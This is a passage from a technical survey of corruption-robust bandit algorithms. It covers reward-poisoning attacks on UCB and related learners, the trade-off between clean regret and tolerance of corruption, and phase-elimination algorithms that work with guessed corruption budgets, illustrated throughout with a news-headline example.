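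Recent work treats the known-budget case as largely settled and studies harder conditions. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) calls d√T + dC optimal and extends the setting to noise with occasional extreme values, which most earlier proofs exclude. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives a known-budget algorithm for problems where an adversary also chooses the true rewards. Algorithms for such problems usually divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that action, so one unit of corruption on an action with probability 0.01 would become an error of 100. The new algorithm limits the estimator's sensitivity directly, which prevents a strong adversary from exploiting rarely chosen actions.

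### When the input budget is too small

All these guarantees assume that the algorithm is given a number Ĉ that is at least the true C. If Ĉ is larger than C, they still hold with Ĉ in place of C.

If Ĉ is too small, SE-WR can permanently drop the best arm. Suppose the news site allows for 100 units of corruption. An attacker hides every click on headline A and fakes one for every reader who ignores headline B, so the site sees averages of 0 and 1. After about 410 showings of each headline, the widened intervals separate and the site drops A. The attacker has used about 455 units by then. The site shows B to all remaining readers and loses about 100,000 clicks. The widened intervals can withstand somewhat more corruption than Ĉ, so one extra unit would not have been enough to eliminate A, but the theorem gives no guarantee above Ĉ.

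Robust Phased Elimination can lose the best action in the same way, but its proof bounds the resulting loss. If the algorithm drops the best action in an epoch of scale m, it keeps some action whose mean is within about d^(3/2)(C − Ĉ)/m of the best. A mistake in a late epoch, when m is large, therefore does little harm. In an early epoch, m is small, so the bound is too loose to be useful and the regret can be linear in T. For this reason, the version for unknown budgets uses larger guesses in the early epochs.

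With α = √d/Ĉ, CW-OFUL's corruption error can reach √d·C/Ĉ. Once this exceeds what β allows for, the true θ may lie outside the confidence region, and the optimistic choice is no longer guaranteed to be nearly as good as the best action. For C > Ĉ, He and colleagues state only the trivial regret bound, of order T. They do not prove that uncorrupted rewards later correct the estimate, though this is possible because CW-OFUL never eliminates an action.

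Overestimating the budget does much less harm than underestimating it. If the news site had allowed for 1,000 units instead of 100, it would have lost about 2,700 more clicks on clean data, but the attacker could not have removed headline A with 455 units.

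## Why UCB and other tuned algorithms fail after little corruption

UCB1 and plain arm elimination do not account for corruption. Their regret without corruption grows like log T, so they play an arm that looks inferior only about log T times. An adversary who falsifies those few rewards controls which arm they favour for the rest of the run.

### Hiding the better headline from UCB1

On the news site, headline A has a mean reward of 0.6 and headline B has 0.5. Suppose an attacker turns every click on A into a non-click and leaves B alone. A's average is then always 0, and its index is just its confidence radius, √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times UCB1 has shown A. The site shows B so often that B's index settles close to 0.5. UCB1 therefore shows A again only while

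√(2 ln t / n) ≥ 0.5, which means n ≤ 8 ln t.

After a million visitors, the site has shown A to about 110 of them (8 ln t). About 60% of those readers would have clicked, so the attacker has hidden about 66 clicks. The site has shown B to the other 999,890 or so, at an expected loss of 0.1 clicks each, so its regret is about 99,989. The bound for UCB1 on clean data was about 1,100.

Most of the attack happens early. UCB1 shows A about 36 times to the first 1,000 visitors, 62 times to the first 10,000 and 87 times to the first 100,000. Each later false zero makes the wait for A's next showing about 13% longer, because after n zeros UCB1 doesn't show A again until roughly round e^(n/8). The attacker could hide A from ten million visitors by erasing only 11 more clicks.

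If the attacker stops, UCB1 eventually tries A again. An honest click then raises A's index, and the site soon returns to the better headline. Arm elimination never shows a headline again after dropping it. The attack that keeps A's average at 0 and B's at 1 took about 455 units against the widened intervals. Against plain elimination, it takes about 122 units, and A is dropped after about 111 showings of each headline.

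Because UCB1 is deterministic, a weak adversary can carry out the same attack, and it costs 66 units under either measure of corruption.

An algorithm's breakdown budget is the order of corruption at which its regret becomes linear in T. For UCB1 on this problem it is at most log T. The constant depends on how far the attacker can lower A's average. To hold it at z, the attacker must corrupt about 2 ln T / (0.5 − z)² showings, at a total cost of

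2 ln T · (0.6 − z) / (0.5 − z)².

Lowering A's average to 0 takes 66 units of corruption, but lowering it only to 0.4 takes about 550, because A then looks nearly as good as B and UCB1 keeps showing it. A click count cannot go below 0, but if the attacker could report any number, a single reward of −4.8 on A's first showing, which takes about 5 units, would keep A's index below 0.5 for all million rounds.

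The attack takes more corruption when both means are close to the lowest possible reward. With click rates of 6% and 5%, the attacker would have to falsify about 9,000 showings and hide about 540 clicks to cause a regret of just under 10,000.

### What published attacks assume and what they cost

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presented the first attacks of this kind on UCB and on ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually plays the arm with the highest average reward so far but sometimes picks an arm at random. The attacker is a strong adversary that does not know the arms' means and tries to make the learner play an inferior target arm in all but a vanishing fraction of the rounds. It may change a reward by any amount. The rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

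An attacker who knew the means could lower every reward from a non-target arm by slightly more than that arm's advantage over the target. The learner would then face an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm. A good algorithm would play the other arms only about log T times. The attacker corrupts rewards only on those plays, so the total corruption is also about log T, and an algorithm that avoids inferior arms better can be deceived with less corruption.

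Raising the target's rewards instead would take far more corruption. A successful attack makes the learner play the target in nearly every round, so the attacker would have to raise the reward nearly every time. On the news site, lifting B's average from 0.5 to just above 0.6 would take about 100,000 units.

To manage without the means, the attacker of Jun and colleagues estimates them from the rewards it sees. Each time the learner plays a non-target arm, it lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a margin m. UCB then plays each non-target arm at most

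2 + 9σ² log T / m²

times, where σ measures the noise. With a constant margin, the cost is of order log T. If the attacker knows T, it can set m near σ√(log T), so that UCB plays each non-target arm only a few times. The cost then falls to order Kσ√(log T), up to log log factors. This is the same saving as the single reward of −4.8 in the example.

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) obtains the √(log T) rate for an attacker who does not know T. The margin grows by 10% with each play of a non-target arm, so it overtakes UCB's slowly growing confidence radius after at most about 14 plays in a million rounds. Zuo also proves that any successful attack on UCB needs total corruption of at least order √(log T). This bound concerns growth rates, and at a million rounds the constants and log log factors can easily outweigh the difference between √(ln T), which is 3.7, and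 ln T, which is 13.8.

The published version, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2024), also covers Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible mean for each arm at random, given the data so far, and plays the arm with the highest draw. Attacking ε-greedy takes more corruption, of order Δ log T, because the learner's random choices lead it to play the better arm about log T times whatever that arm's observed average is, and the attacker has to corrupt the reward each time.

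In the online attack of Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, the attacker does not even need to know which algorithm the learner uses. It can force linear regret at a logarithmic cost. The logarithm depends on the learner, though. By the argument above, the cost follows the number of times the learner tries non-target arms, so an algorithm that explores √T times would be correspondingly more expensive to attack. (A theorem in the next section turns this into a limit on every algorithm.)

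Liu and Shroff also study a site that records clicks during the day and updates its algorithm at night. An attacker with access to the day's log can edit it before the update. For ε-greedy and UCB, finding the smallest edit that makes the target look best is a quadratic program with linear constraints. This program always has a solution, and a computer can find it quickly. Unlike the online attack, this one is meant to control only the learner's next choice.

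An attacker who must finish before the learner starts has a much harder task. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) analyses such attacks on a UCB learner that begins with a poisoned log, when rewards have a bounded range. The attacker must raise the target arm's average enough that up to T honest rewards don't undo the effect, and must shrink the other arms' confidence radii so that UCB doesn't return to them. The best balance between the two requires corruption of order T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3), or about 24,000 at a million rounds, ignoring constants, even when the target is almost as good as the best arm.

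| Work | Learner | Attacker | Cost, for a fixed number of arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues | UCB, ε-greedy | sees each action; any change | log T |
| Liu and Shroff | any algorithm with sublinear regret | sees each action; does not know the algorithm | log T |
| Zuo | UCB, Thompson sampling | sees each action; any change | √(log T), up to log log factors |
| *Beyond Reward Suppression* | UCB with a poisoned log | acts only before the start; bounded rewards | T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3) |

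So a small budget is enough only if the attacker can respond during the run, and the very smallest budgets also require rewards with no lower bound.

There is less evidence on standard algorithms for linear bandits. Li, Lou and Shan (2019) remark in passing, in *Stochastic Linear Optimization with Adversarial Corruption*, that OFUL and an earlier optimistic algorithm, ConfidenceBall, suffer linear regret even when the corruption appears small. The case of perpendicular actions makes this plausible, because OFUL's index is then roughly an action's average reward plus β/√n, where n is the number of times the action has been played and β² is of order log T for fixed d. If the attacker holds the best action's average at 0 and the second-best action has mean 0.5, OFUL stops playing the best action after trying it about 4β² times, which is again logarithmic in T.

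### The same failure by bad luck

Even without an attacker, the good arm's first rewards sometimes look bad by chance. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) calculated how often this happens. They call an algorithm optimized if its expected regret matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound, including the constant. Examples include Thompson sampling and KL-UCB, a version of UCB that replaces the Hoeffding radius with one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

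If the first readers to whom KL-UCB shows headline A on the news site all happen not to click, A looks like an arm with mean 0. To leading order, an optimized algorithm plays such an arm ln T / kl(0, 0.5) times before it prefers B for the rest of the million rounds. This is about 20 times, since kl(0, 0.5) = ln 2. The probability that 20 honest readers in a row ignore A is 0.4²⁰, which is about 1 in 100 million, or T^(−1.32) as a power of the horizon.

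In general, a run of bad luck might make A look like an arm with some mean z below 0.5. The learner then plays A about ln T / kl(z, 0.5) times, and the chance that an arm with true mean 0.6 produces such data is about

T^(−kl(z, 0.6) / kl(z, 0.5)).

Large regret is most likely to occur through the z that makes this ratio smallest. For clicks it is z = 0, which gives the exponent −1.32. Normally distributed rewards have no lowest value, and when their variance is known, the ratio approaches 1 as z goes to minus infinity. Fan and Glynn prove that in this case the probability of a regret above x is about 1/x on a logarithmic scale, for x from any small power of T up to a fraction of T. They call this a tail exponent of −1.

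A regret tail with exponent −1 is the heaviest compatible with logarithmic expected regret. If the probability that regret exceeds x is 1/x for every x up to T, the rare runs with large regret alone add about log T to the expectation. An optimized algorithm has a tail this heavy. Higher moments of its regret are therefore much larger, and the second moment grows almost in proportion to T even though the mean grows only like log T.

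Clicks are a milder case, but the difference disappears as the arms' means get closer. With means of 0.51 and 0.5, the exponent for KL-UCB is about −1.03.

The learner could instead overrate the inferior arm, but this is much less likely. It keeps playing an arm that it overrates, so the mistake would need a lucky streak lasting a fraction of all T rounds. Fan and Glynn confirm that when an optimized algorithm suffers large regret, the averages of the inferior arms are almost always accurate. The learner has misjudged the good arm, based on a few early plays.

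### Wrong assumptions about the noise

So far the algorithm's assumptions have been correct. Fan and Glynn also consider KL-UCB designed for normal rewards with variance σ², but run on rewards whose actual variance is σ₀². The tail exponent is then −σ²/σ₀². If σ₀² is even slightly larger than σ², the exponent is above −1, and the expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²) rather than log T.

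How much this matters at a realistic horizon depends on the size of the error. If the true variance is 25% larger than the assumed one, the power is T^0.2. At a million rounds that is about 16, only slightly more than ln T, so the theoretical failure would be hard to notice. If the true variance is double the assumed one, the power is √T, which is 1,000 at the same horizon.

Correlated rewards have a similar effect, even when their mean and variance are exactly as the algorithm assumes. If an arm's rewards are normal and each depends partly on the previous one, with a correlation of ρ between successive rewards, the exponent is at least −(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is −1/3 for a correlation of one half. Successive rewards partly repeat the same information, so a run of bad rewards is more likely than the algorithm assumes.

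Clicks can cluster too, for instance when many readers arrive from the same link. In an example with mean click rates of 0.8 and 0.7, independent clicks give KL-UCB an exponent of −1.34. If the better arm's chance of a click is instead 0.85 after a click and 0.6 after a non-click, its average is still 0.8, but the exponent rises to −0.76 and regret is no longer logarithmic. Fan and Glynn assume that an arm's sequence of rewards pauses while the learner plays other arms. On a website, the clustering would often fade during that time, so the example probably overstates the danger there.

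### The price of a lighter tail

The obvious remedy is to explore more. Widening KL-UCB's confidence bounds enough to play each inferior arm 1 + b times as often lowers the tail exponent to −(1 + b) or below, but it also multiplies the expected regret by 1 + b. Fan and Glynn prove that this increase is unavoidable, because any algorithm whose tail exponent is at most −(1 + b) on every problem in the class has expected regret at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins bound. For normal rewards, the wider bounds also keep the regret logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one.

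On the news site, the Lai–Robbins figure was a regret of about 68. Doubling the exploration would raise the regret to about 136, a small increase compared with a loss of 100,000.

UCB1 already has a safety margin of this kind. Its radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers every distribution on [0, 1], and is twice that of an algorithm optimized for normal rewards with variance 1/4, the largest variance possible on that range. Doubling the radius means four times as many plays, so b = 3 and the exponent is −4 or lower. For click rates of 0.6 and 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formula gives about −6.9, so the chance that bad luck keeps UCB1 off headline A for most of a million rounds is about 10⁻⁴¹.

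This multiple of log T still leaves a tail that falls only as a power of T. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, ask what a learner gains if it gives up logarithmic regret altogether. They allow the expected regret to grow like T^β on each fixed problem, and like T^α in the worst case over all problems. The smallest achievable probabilities of a regret above x, for large x and up to constants and logarithms in the exponent, are as follows:

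| Guarantee on the expected regret | Smallest probability of regret above x |
|---|---|
| T^β on each fixed problem, T known | exp(−T^β) |
| T^β on each fixed problem, T unknown | exp(−x^β) |
| T^α in the worst case | exp(−x / T^(1−α)) |

The first row follows from how often the learner plays a suspect arm. With regret of order T^β, it plays that arm about T^β times, and the chance that all those plays mislead it falls exponentially with their number. If β = 0, the exponent no longer grows as a power of T, which is the heavy tail that Fan and Glynn found. With β = 1/4 and a million rounds, T^β is about 32. Clean regret is then about 32 times the logarithmic rate, ignoring constants, and the probability that all those plays mislead the learner is of order e⁻³², or about 10⁻¹⁴.

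A learner that does not know T is worse off than one that does, because it cannot do as much of its exploration at the start. About x rounds of bad choices are enough to cause a regret of x, and by then a learner that does not know T has explored only about x^β times.

According to the third row, a learner that guarantees only √T regret in the worst case can reduce the probability of a regret of 100,000 in a million rounds to e⁻¹⁰⁰. Heavy tails therefore come from requiring near-logarithmic regret on every fixed problem. A learner can meet the gap-independent benchmark √(KT) without them.

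The algorithm that achieves these rates when T is known is arm elimination with a different radius, the smaller of

η₁ (T/K)^α √(ln T) / n and η₂ √(T^β ln T / n),

where η₁ and η₂ are constants. The second expression is the usual radius multiplied by T^(β/2). The first falls as 1/n, like the allowance C/n for a known corruption budget, although Simchi-Levi and colleagues introduce it to control chance and not an adversary. When β is positive, an error in the assumed noise variance changes only the constants in the regret bound, so the learner no longer has to know the variance to keep its rate.

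### Bad luck, wrong assumptions and attack

All three failures begin with a few misleading rewards from the best arm, but more exploration helps much more against some than others. If the chance that n uncorrupted plays mislead the learner is pⁿ, doubling n squares that chance. For KL-UCB on the news site, going from 20 plays to 40 lowers it from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶. A wrong variance or correlation makes p larger than the algorithm assumes. But the rewards still average out to the true means, so a wide enough radius restores the logarithmic rate.

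An attacker doesn't have to wait for an unlikely event. Making 20 results all read zero takes about 12 hidden clicks, and making 40 read zero takes about 24. The KL-UCB rule that Fan and Glynn analyse has a slightly larger exploration term, so at this horizon its figures are nearer 28 zeros and 17 clicks than 20 and 12. Doubling the exploration squares the probability that the zeros occur by chance, but only doubles the number of clicks the attacker must hide. Under UCB1, an attacker can cause an accident with a probability near 10⁻⁴¹ by hiding 66 clicks. A light tail on honest data is therefore no evidence that an algorithm can withstand corruption.

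A more robust average, discussed later, could limit the effect of one wild report such as the −4.8. It cannot help when the attacker has falsified every click on headline A, because the learner's data then contain no information about the true click rate. To withstand an attacker who can hide 1,000 clicks, the site must show A enough times to exhaust that budget, even while A appears to be the worse headline. If the budget grows as a power of T, the number of showings must too, and a learner that plays every suspect arm that often no longer has logarithmic regret.

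## Good clean regret limits the corruption a learner can survive

UCB1 and KL-UCB fail because they play a bad-looking arm only a few times. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that every algorithm with low clean regret has the same weakness. Suppose an algorithm does not know the corruption budget and guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret of at most R ≤ T/16 on uncorrupted rewards. Then there is a bandit problem on which a strong adversary with a budget of C = 2R makes the algorithm's regret linear in T, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

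For two headlines and a million visitors, the benchmark √(KT) is about 1,400. Any algorithm that guarantees a clean regret of 1,400 clicks can therefore lose a constant fraction of all the site's clicks if an adversary falsifies 2,800 clicks.

### Two problems that produce the same data

The proof compares two bandit problems, one clean and one corrupted. In both, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Arm 2 always gives 0 in the clean problem and always gives 1 in the corrupted problem, where the adversary hides arm 2's rewards from the learner.

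1. In the clean problem, arm 2 is worse by 1/2, so each play of it adds 1/2 to the regret. The total regret is at most R, so the learner plays arm 2 at most 2R times.
2. In the corrupted problem, the adversary changes arm 2's reward from 1 to 0 each time the learner plays it. Each change uses one unit of the budget. Plays of arm 1 cost the adversary nothing.
3. As long as the budget lasts, the learner sees what it would have seen in the clean problem. Its choices depend only on what it has seen and on its own random draws, so with the same draws it makes the same choices. It plays arm 2 at most 2R times, and a budget of 2R lasts for all T rounds.
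4. Arm 2 is really the better arm by 1/2, and the learner plays arm 1 in at least T − 2R rounds. Its regret is therefore at least (T − 2R)/2.

With R = 1,400 and a million rounds, the regret is at least 498,600. This bound holds with the same probability, 1 − δ, as the clean guarantee in step 1, because every run that meets that guarantee leads to the large regret in step 4.

The adversary only has to recognise arm 2. It doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm, its estimates or even R. Better statistical methods can't help the learner, because the data are identical in the two problems. The learner could tell them apart only by playing arm 2 until the adversary ran out of budget, and in the clean problem those extra plays would violate the regret guarantee.

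Bogunovic and colleagues use less extreme means, 1/4 and 1/8 in the clean problem and 1/4 and 3/8 in the corrupted one. The learner can then play arm 2 at most 8R times, and hiding each play takes 1/4 unit of corruption, so the total is again 2R. In general, if arm 2 is worse by Δ in the clean problem and better by Δ in the corrupted one, the learner can play it at most R/Δ times and hiding each play takes 2Δ units, so the total is 2R for any Δ.

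The factor of 2 is not a sharp threshold. If arm 2's true reward in the example above were 0.55 instead of 1, a budget of 1.1R would be enough to hide it, and the regret would still be linear, at about T/20.

The printed proof mistakenly moves from one problem to the other by changing arm 2's feature vector. A linear bandit learner knows the feature vectors, so it could tell the problems apart. The rest of the proof works as written if the vectors stay fixed and θ changes instead. For example, the actions (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2) have means 1/4 and 1/8 when θ = (1/2, 1/4), and means 1/4 and 3/8 when θ = (1/2, 3/4).

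These two actions are perpendicular, so the problem is a two-armed bandit in linear notation, and the theorem doesn't depend on linear structure. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* states it directly for finite-armed bandits, with a budget of order R.

### More arms make the attack cheaper

With many arms, the learner has to divide its exploration among them, and an adversary can target the arm it explores least. He et al. used this to extend the theorem to d dimensions. If an algorithm's expected clean regret is at most R on every problem, a strong adversary with a budget of order R/d can force linear expected regret.

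The proof uses d perpendicular actions and rewards without noise. In the clean problem, action 1 has mean reward 1/4 and the others have mean reward 1/8. Each play of an inferior action adds 1/8 to the regret, so a learner with expected regret at most R makes at most 8R such plays on average. There are d − 1 inferior actions, so at least one of them receives at most 8R/(d − 1) plays on average. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds twice its average with probability at most 1/2), the learner plays that action at most 16R/(d − 1) times with probability at least 1/2.

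In the corrupted problem, that neglected action has mean reward 3/8. The adversary lowers its reward to 1/8 each time the learner plays it. Each play adds 1/4 to the total corruption, so a total of about 4R/(d − 1) is enough. In at least half of all runs, the learner never finds the best action.

Because the actions are perpendicular, the same calculation applies to an ordinary bandit with K = d arms. Suppose the news site has 101 headlines and its clean regret matches √(KT), about 10,050. The budget needed is 4 × 10,050/100, or about 400 false clicks. With two headlines, the same formula gives about 5,700. With 101 headlines, the site explores about 7 times as much in total, but it must spread that exploration over 100 inferior headlines instead of one. Unlike in the two-armed proof, the choice of target depends on the algorithm, since someone has to work out which headline the site will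 neglect.

For linear bandits, the clean regret benchmark is d√T, and dividing it by d gives a corruption budget of order √T, regardless of dimension. For K arms, dividing √(KT) by K gives a budget of order √(T/K).

### Knowing the budget

The impossibility theorem also implies that any algorithm able to withstand a budget of C must have a clean regret of more than C/2 on the clean problem in the proof. This includes algorithms that are told C, since the theorem applies to them once their input is fixed. Elimination with widened intervals is consistent with this bound, because its clean regret rises with the budget it allows for.

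The proof doesn't apply to a learner that knows the corruption budget C, because such a learner is given a different value of C in each problem and can explore more in the corrupted one.

Knowing the budget can greatly reduce regret. With two arms, a million rounds and C = 2,800, the regret bound for a learner that knows C, √(KT log T) + KC, is about 10,900, ignoring constants. A learner that does not know C and guarantees a clean regret of at most 1,400 can have a regret of 498,600.

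*Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) finds the same separation in a pricing problem. A seller posts prices for items whose value to the buyer depends smoothly on d known features, and learns only whether each item sells. The adversary sees the price and can reverse this feedback in up to C rounds. If every item is worth 0.5, each price above 0.5 loses the sale and adds 0.5 to the regret, so a seller with clean regret R can try such prices at most 2R times. If every item is instead worth 1, the adversary can make those sales look like refusals with C = 2R reversals, and the seller keeps charging at most 0.5 in all other rounds.

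With one feature, the paper's algorithm for an unknown budget has regret of order √T + C√T, up to logarithms. If the seller knows the budget, they can use it to choose how often to test higher prices, which lowers the regret to order √T + √(CT). Over a million rounds with C = 100, the corruption term is 100,000 when the budget is unknown and 10,000 when it is known. The paper also proves that regret of order √(CT) is unavoidable even with full knowledge of how the adversary behaves.

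Recent work on strong adversaries often still assumes that the learner knows the corruption budget C. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) assumes this for its main algorithm, which covers rewards such as clicks and counts. It leaves the case of an unknown budget to an appendix.

### An adversary that moves first

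Step 2 of the proof requires the adversary to see the learner's action. If the learner spreads its 2,800 plays of arm 2 at random over a million rounds, a strong adversary can still corrupt all of them with 2,800 units of corruption, but a weak adversary can't see which rounds they fall in and would have to corrupt all million. The theorem still holds for a weak adversary if the learner is deterministic, because the adversary can then predict its plays.

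Gupta and colleagues use a randomised algorithm to obtain clean regret that grows only like a power of log T and a corruption term of order KC∞, without knowing the budget. The theorem rules out this combination against a strong adversary. They also study a milder case, in which the adversary corrupts each round independently with a fixed probability η that the learner doesn't know. This is equivalent to shifting each arm's mean by at most η. Ordinary arm elimination then has regret of order ηT + Σ 1/Δ, up to logarithms. It needs no special protection because the adversary can't concentrate its corruption on the few plays of a suspect arm.

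Low clean regret still limits robustness somewhat under the weak adversary. Lykouris and colleagues show that if an algorithm for two-armed bandits has clean regret at most of order (log T)^(1+a)/Δ, for some a below 1, then at some corruption level between two chosen powers of T, its regret is nearly as large as the lower power. The regret in this lower bound is no larger than the corruption, whereas a strong adversary can cause regret of order T with a budget of order log T.

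### Weaker guarantees and cheaper information

A learner can withstand more corruption if it accepts a worse clean guarantee. With R = T^(3/4), or about 31,600 at a million rounds, the proof gives linear regret only at a budget of about 63,200. The theorem leaves open what happens below that budget, and Bogunovic and colleagues left this exchange to future work. (The next section describes algorithms that achieve it.)

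Replacing a high-probability guarantee with one on expected regret changes only the constants. If the expected clean regret is R, the learner in the two-armed proof plays arm 2 at most 2R times on average, and by Markov's inequality at most 20R times in at least 90% of runs. A corruption budget of 20R therefore produces linear regret at least 90% of the time. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between a fast algorithm and a cautious one doesn't help, because the fast one would still fail in half of all runs and the expected regret would still be linear.

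Measuring regret on corrupted rewards doesn't help either, since it changes the regret by at most C = 2R, which is small compared with T.

Step 1 also assumes that the learner can find out about arm 2 only by playing it and paying for the mistake. Bogunovic and colleagues study a linear problem in which this is false. The feature vectors change every round and include small random perturbations, so the actions that currently look best still point in varied directions and provide information about all of θ. A greedy algorithm, which always plays the action with the highest estimated reward, then has regret of order

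(√(dT) + C)/λ₀,

up to logarithms, against a strong adversary and without knowing C. The number λ₀ measures how well the chosen actions cover every direction.

In a simulation with 25 actions, 5,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 50, they attacked the greedy algorithm by reversing the sign of the expected rewards. Its regret was still growing linearly at the end without perturbations, but had almost stopped growing with large enough ones. The required diversity, which He and colleagues call a stringent assumption, rules out the fixed actions used in the impossibility proof. But the example shows that low clean regret makes a learner vulnerable to corruption only when it must incur regret to gain information.

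### Why the corruption term becomes quadratic

The usual goal is a regret bound of the form √T + f(C), where f(C) is the additional term for corruption and f(0) = 0. If such a bound holds for every T and every C, the theorem determines how fast f must grow.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the clean regret is R = √T. A budget of C = 2√T therefore forces a regret of at least T/2 − √T. The bound has to allow for this, so

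√T + f(C) ≥ T/2 − √T.

Since C = 2√T, we can replace T with C²/4, which gives

f(C) ≥ C²/8 − C.

For C = 1,000, f must be at least 124,000, whereas the corruption term for a two-armed learner that is given C is of order 2,000. If the clean regret is A√T for some constant A, the coefficient of C² becomes 1/(8A²), but the bound is still quadratic in C. Even with the extra factor of log T that Bogunovic and colleagues allow on the corruption term, f must still be of order C²/log C, up to further logarithms.

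The number of arms also affects this term. A K-armed learner with clean regret √(KT) can fail at a budget C of order √(T/K). At that budget T is of order KC², so f must be too. This agrees with the bound √(KT) + KC² that *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves for an unknown budget. In linear bandits with clean regret d√T, the same argument gives C² with no factor of d.

The calculation uses a particular horizon for each budget, T = C²/4, so it does not prove that a budget of C always causes a loss of order C². A budget of 1,000 can cause a loss of that order over 250,000 rounds. Over 100 million rounds, the clean regret is 10,000, and the theorem does not imply a large additional loss from the same budget. Bogunovic and colleagues left open whether the quadratic term was necessary for budgets between T^(1/4) and T^(1/2). It is not, because CW-OFUL with a fixed input of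 √T keeps regret of order d√T for every budget up to √T. A regret term for corruption that depends only on C must cover the worst horizon for each budget, which makes it quadratic.

### Why logarithmic clean regret is worse

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* points out that no algorithm can have a regret bound of polylog(T) + C^α against a strong adversary, for any fixed α, where C is the corruption budget. Let L be the polylog(T) term, a power of log T that bounds the regret without corruption. With a budget of 2L, the adversary can force regret of at least T/2 − L, but the bound allows only L + (2L)^α. For large enough T, T/2 − L exceeds this bound, because L and (2L)^α grow only as powers of log T.

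If the clean bound is (ln T)², L is about 191 at a million rounds, so the budget is 382. With α = 2, the proposed bound allows a regret of about 146,000, but the adversary can force nearly 500,000, which contradicts the bound. With α = 3, the proposed bound exceeds T at a million rounds, so it holds trivially, and the contradiction appears only after somewhat more than a billion rounds.

To satisfy the theorem, a corruption term would have to grow faster than any power of C. If the clean regret is (ln T)², a budget of C can ruin the learner over a horizon of about e^√(C/2), so f(C) must be roughly that large. If the clean regret is ln T, the horizon is about e^(C/2). This matches the attack on UCB1, where each additional false zero multiplied how long the better headline stayed hidden.

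The limit depends on a learner's clean regret on an easy problem, where the arms differ by 1/2. Meeting the gap-independent benchmark √(KT) does not protect a learner that identifies clearly inferior arms after about log T plays. To withstand 1,000 units of corruption, a learner must have a clean regret of more than 500 on the two-armed problem in the proof. UCB1's clean regret bound on that problem is about 221 over a million rounds.

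## The frontier between clean regret and robustness

This section assumes a strong adversary throughout. Any learner that guarantees clean regret R without knowing the corruption budget C can fail when the adversary's budget is of order R. Several algorithms come close to this limit. Two of them lower their guess of C during the run, but a known-budget algorithm run with a single fixed guess has guarantees at least as good, up to logarithms.

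### Which exponents are possible

The argument that forces a quadratic corruption term when the clean regret is √T extends to other rates. Suppose an algorithm for a fixed number of arms guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β for every T and C, with α at least 1/2 and below 1. A budget of order T^α can make its regret linear, so the second term must satisfy

T^(αβ) ≥ T, which means β ≥ 1/α.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves this and a similar result for guarantees of the form T^α · C^β, where C is at least 1. The same substitution gives α + αβ ≥ 1, so β ≥ 1/α − 1.

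With α = 1/2, the best possible forms are √T + C² and C√T. With α = 2/3, they are T^(2/3) + C^(3/2) and T^(2/3)·√C.

The product form is no better a guarantee than the sum form, despite its smaller exponent on C. For a given α, both reach T at the same budget, C = T^α. Below that budget, the product is at least as large as each term of the sum: it is at least T^α, and it exceeds C^(1/α) by a factor of T^α/C. The sum is therefore at most twice the product, and it can be much smaller. With α = 1/2, a million rounds and C = 100, the sum is 11,000 and the product is 100,000.

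### Guesses that shrink

The unknown-budget algorithm in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* is called PE-WR, for phase elimination with wide confidence radius. It works in phases:

1. Play all remaining arms equally often. The first phase lasts K rounds, and each later phase lasts twice as long as the one before.
2. Compute each arm's average from this phase's rewards only.
3. Permanently drop every arm whose average is below the best one by more than twice the widened radius, with a guess Ĉ in place of C.
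4. Halve the guess for the next phase, except that the guess never exceeds a cap of √(T/K).

On the news site, with two headlines and a million visitors, the guess is capped at 707. It is 512 in the phase that shows each headline 512 times, 256 in the phase that shows each 1,024 times, and 16 in the phase that shows each 16,384 times. Once the guess is below its cap, multiplying it by the number of showings per headline always gives 262,144, about a quarter of T.

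In phases where the guess is at least C, which Bogunovic and colleagues call safe, the best arm survives with high probability. In an unsafe phase, where the guess is below C, the adversary may be able to remove the best arm, and the learner will never play it again.

Suppose the rule drops the best arm in a phase with n plays of each arm. Then the best arm's average must trail another arm's by more than 2Ĉ/n plus an allowance for chance. Corruption and chance together can shift this difference by at most 2C/n plus the same allowance, so the other arm's true mean is less than 2(C − Ĉ)/n below the best arm's.

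This is why the regret from losing the best arm late stays limited. An unsafe phase on the news site has Ĉ = 262,144/n below C, so n is larger than 262,144/C. The loss per round is then below 2C²/262,144, which adds up to at most about 8C² over a million rounds. With more than two arms, the adversary can do the same to the best remaining arm in later phases, but n doubles each time, so the later losses at most double the total.

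For example, an adversary with 100 units must wait for the phase with a guess of 64 and 4,096 showings of each headline. It can then remove headline A only if A is better by less than 0.018, so the removal would lose at most about 17,300 clicks over the remaining visitors. If the guess were 64 after only 50 showings, the same formula would allow a difference of 1.44, which is no protection.

Bogunovic and colleagues use the same idea in the unknown-budget version of Robust Phased Elimination. The loss per round after an epoch of scale m is, as noted earlier, at most of order m₀√d·C/m. Their schedule ensures that at most about m·C/(m₀√d) rounds follow the first unsafe epoch. The product is C², and the dimension cancels. With K actions, the regret is of order

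√(dT log K) + d^(3/2) C log T + C²,

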